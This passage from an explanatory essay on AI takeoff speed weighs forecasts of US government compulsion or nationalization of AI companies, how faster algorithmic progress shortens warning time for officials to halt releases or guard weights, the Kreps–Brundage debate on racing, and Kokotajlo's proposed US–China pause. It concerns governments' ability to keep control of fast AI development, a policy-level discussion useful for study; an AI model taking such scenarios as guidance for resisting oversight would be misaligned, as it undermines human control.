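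The workshop's estimate is better evidence than a lone prediction, but it is still very uncertain. Participants' average range ran from 11% to 61%, and the discussion barely changed their minds. They also answered before the government had compelled any AI company to do anything. They gave only a 3% chance that the government would legally compel a company to build the AI, and a 4% chance that it would nationalize one midway. The events of June 2026 might have raised those figures a little.

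A tenfold speed-up in algorithms would make overall progress about 5.5 times as fast, so a year's warning would shrink to just over two months, about as long as the June order on hacking took. At that speed, a government with an order already prepared could only just keep up, and one that needed a new law and a new agency almost certainly could not.

Both views are plausible because they concern different levels of control. In a fast takeoff, officials could quickly stop a release, demand access to a model or guard its weights, especially if the company agreed. They would need longer to take over running the company unless it cooperated, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. A company that resisted could delay them considerably by going to court, although a president who feared losing a war might ignore the court.

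Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether speed itself is dangerous. Kreps argues that a long period in which countries cannot tell how capable their rivals' AI is poses the greater risk, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Brundage replies that racing leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends heavily on the race being open. In 2026 American officials classified their thresholds and Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence about its own speed, so faster progress under present conditions would probably cause more accidents without making rivals' capabilities much clearer.

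Governments can also influence takeoff speed. If an early trigger led them to halve the pace, every warning time would double. Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of something like its proposed agreement between the United States and China at 5 to 20%. In the Rodriguez and Cox interview, Kokotajlo warns that if such an agreement collapsed, companies might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times more computing power than before. Takeoff would then be faster, and warnings shorter, than if nobody had paused. His plan therefore calls for destroying the data centers built after the agreement if the agreement breaks down.
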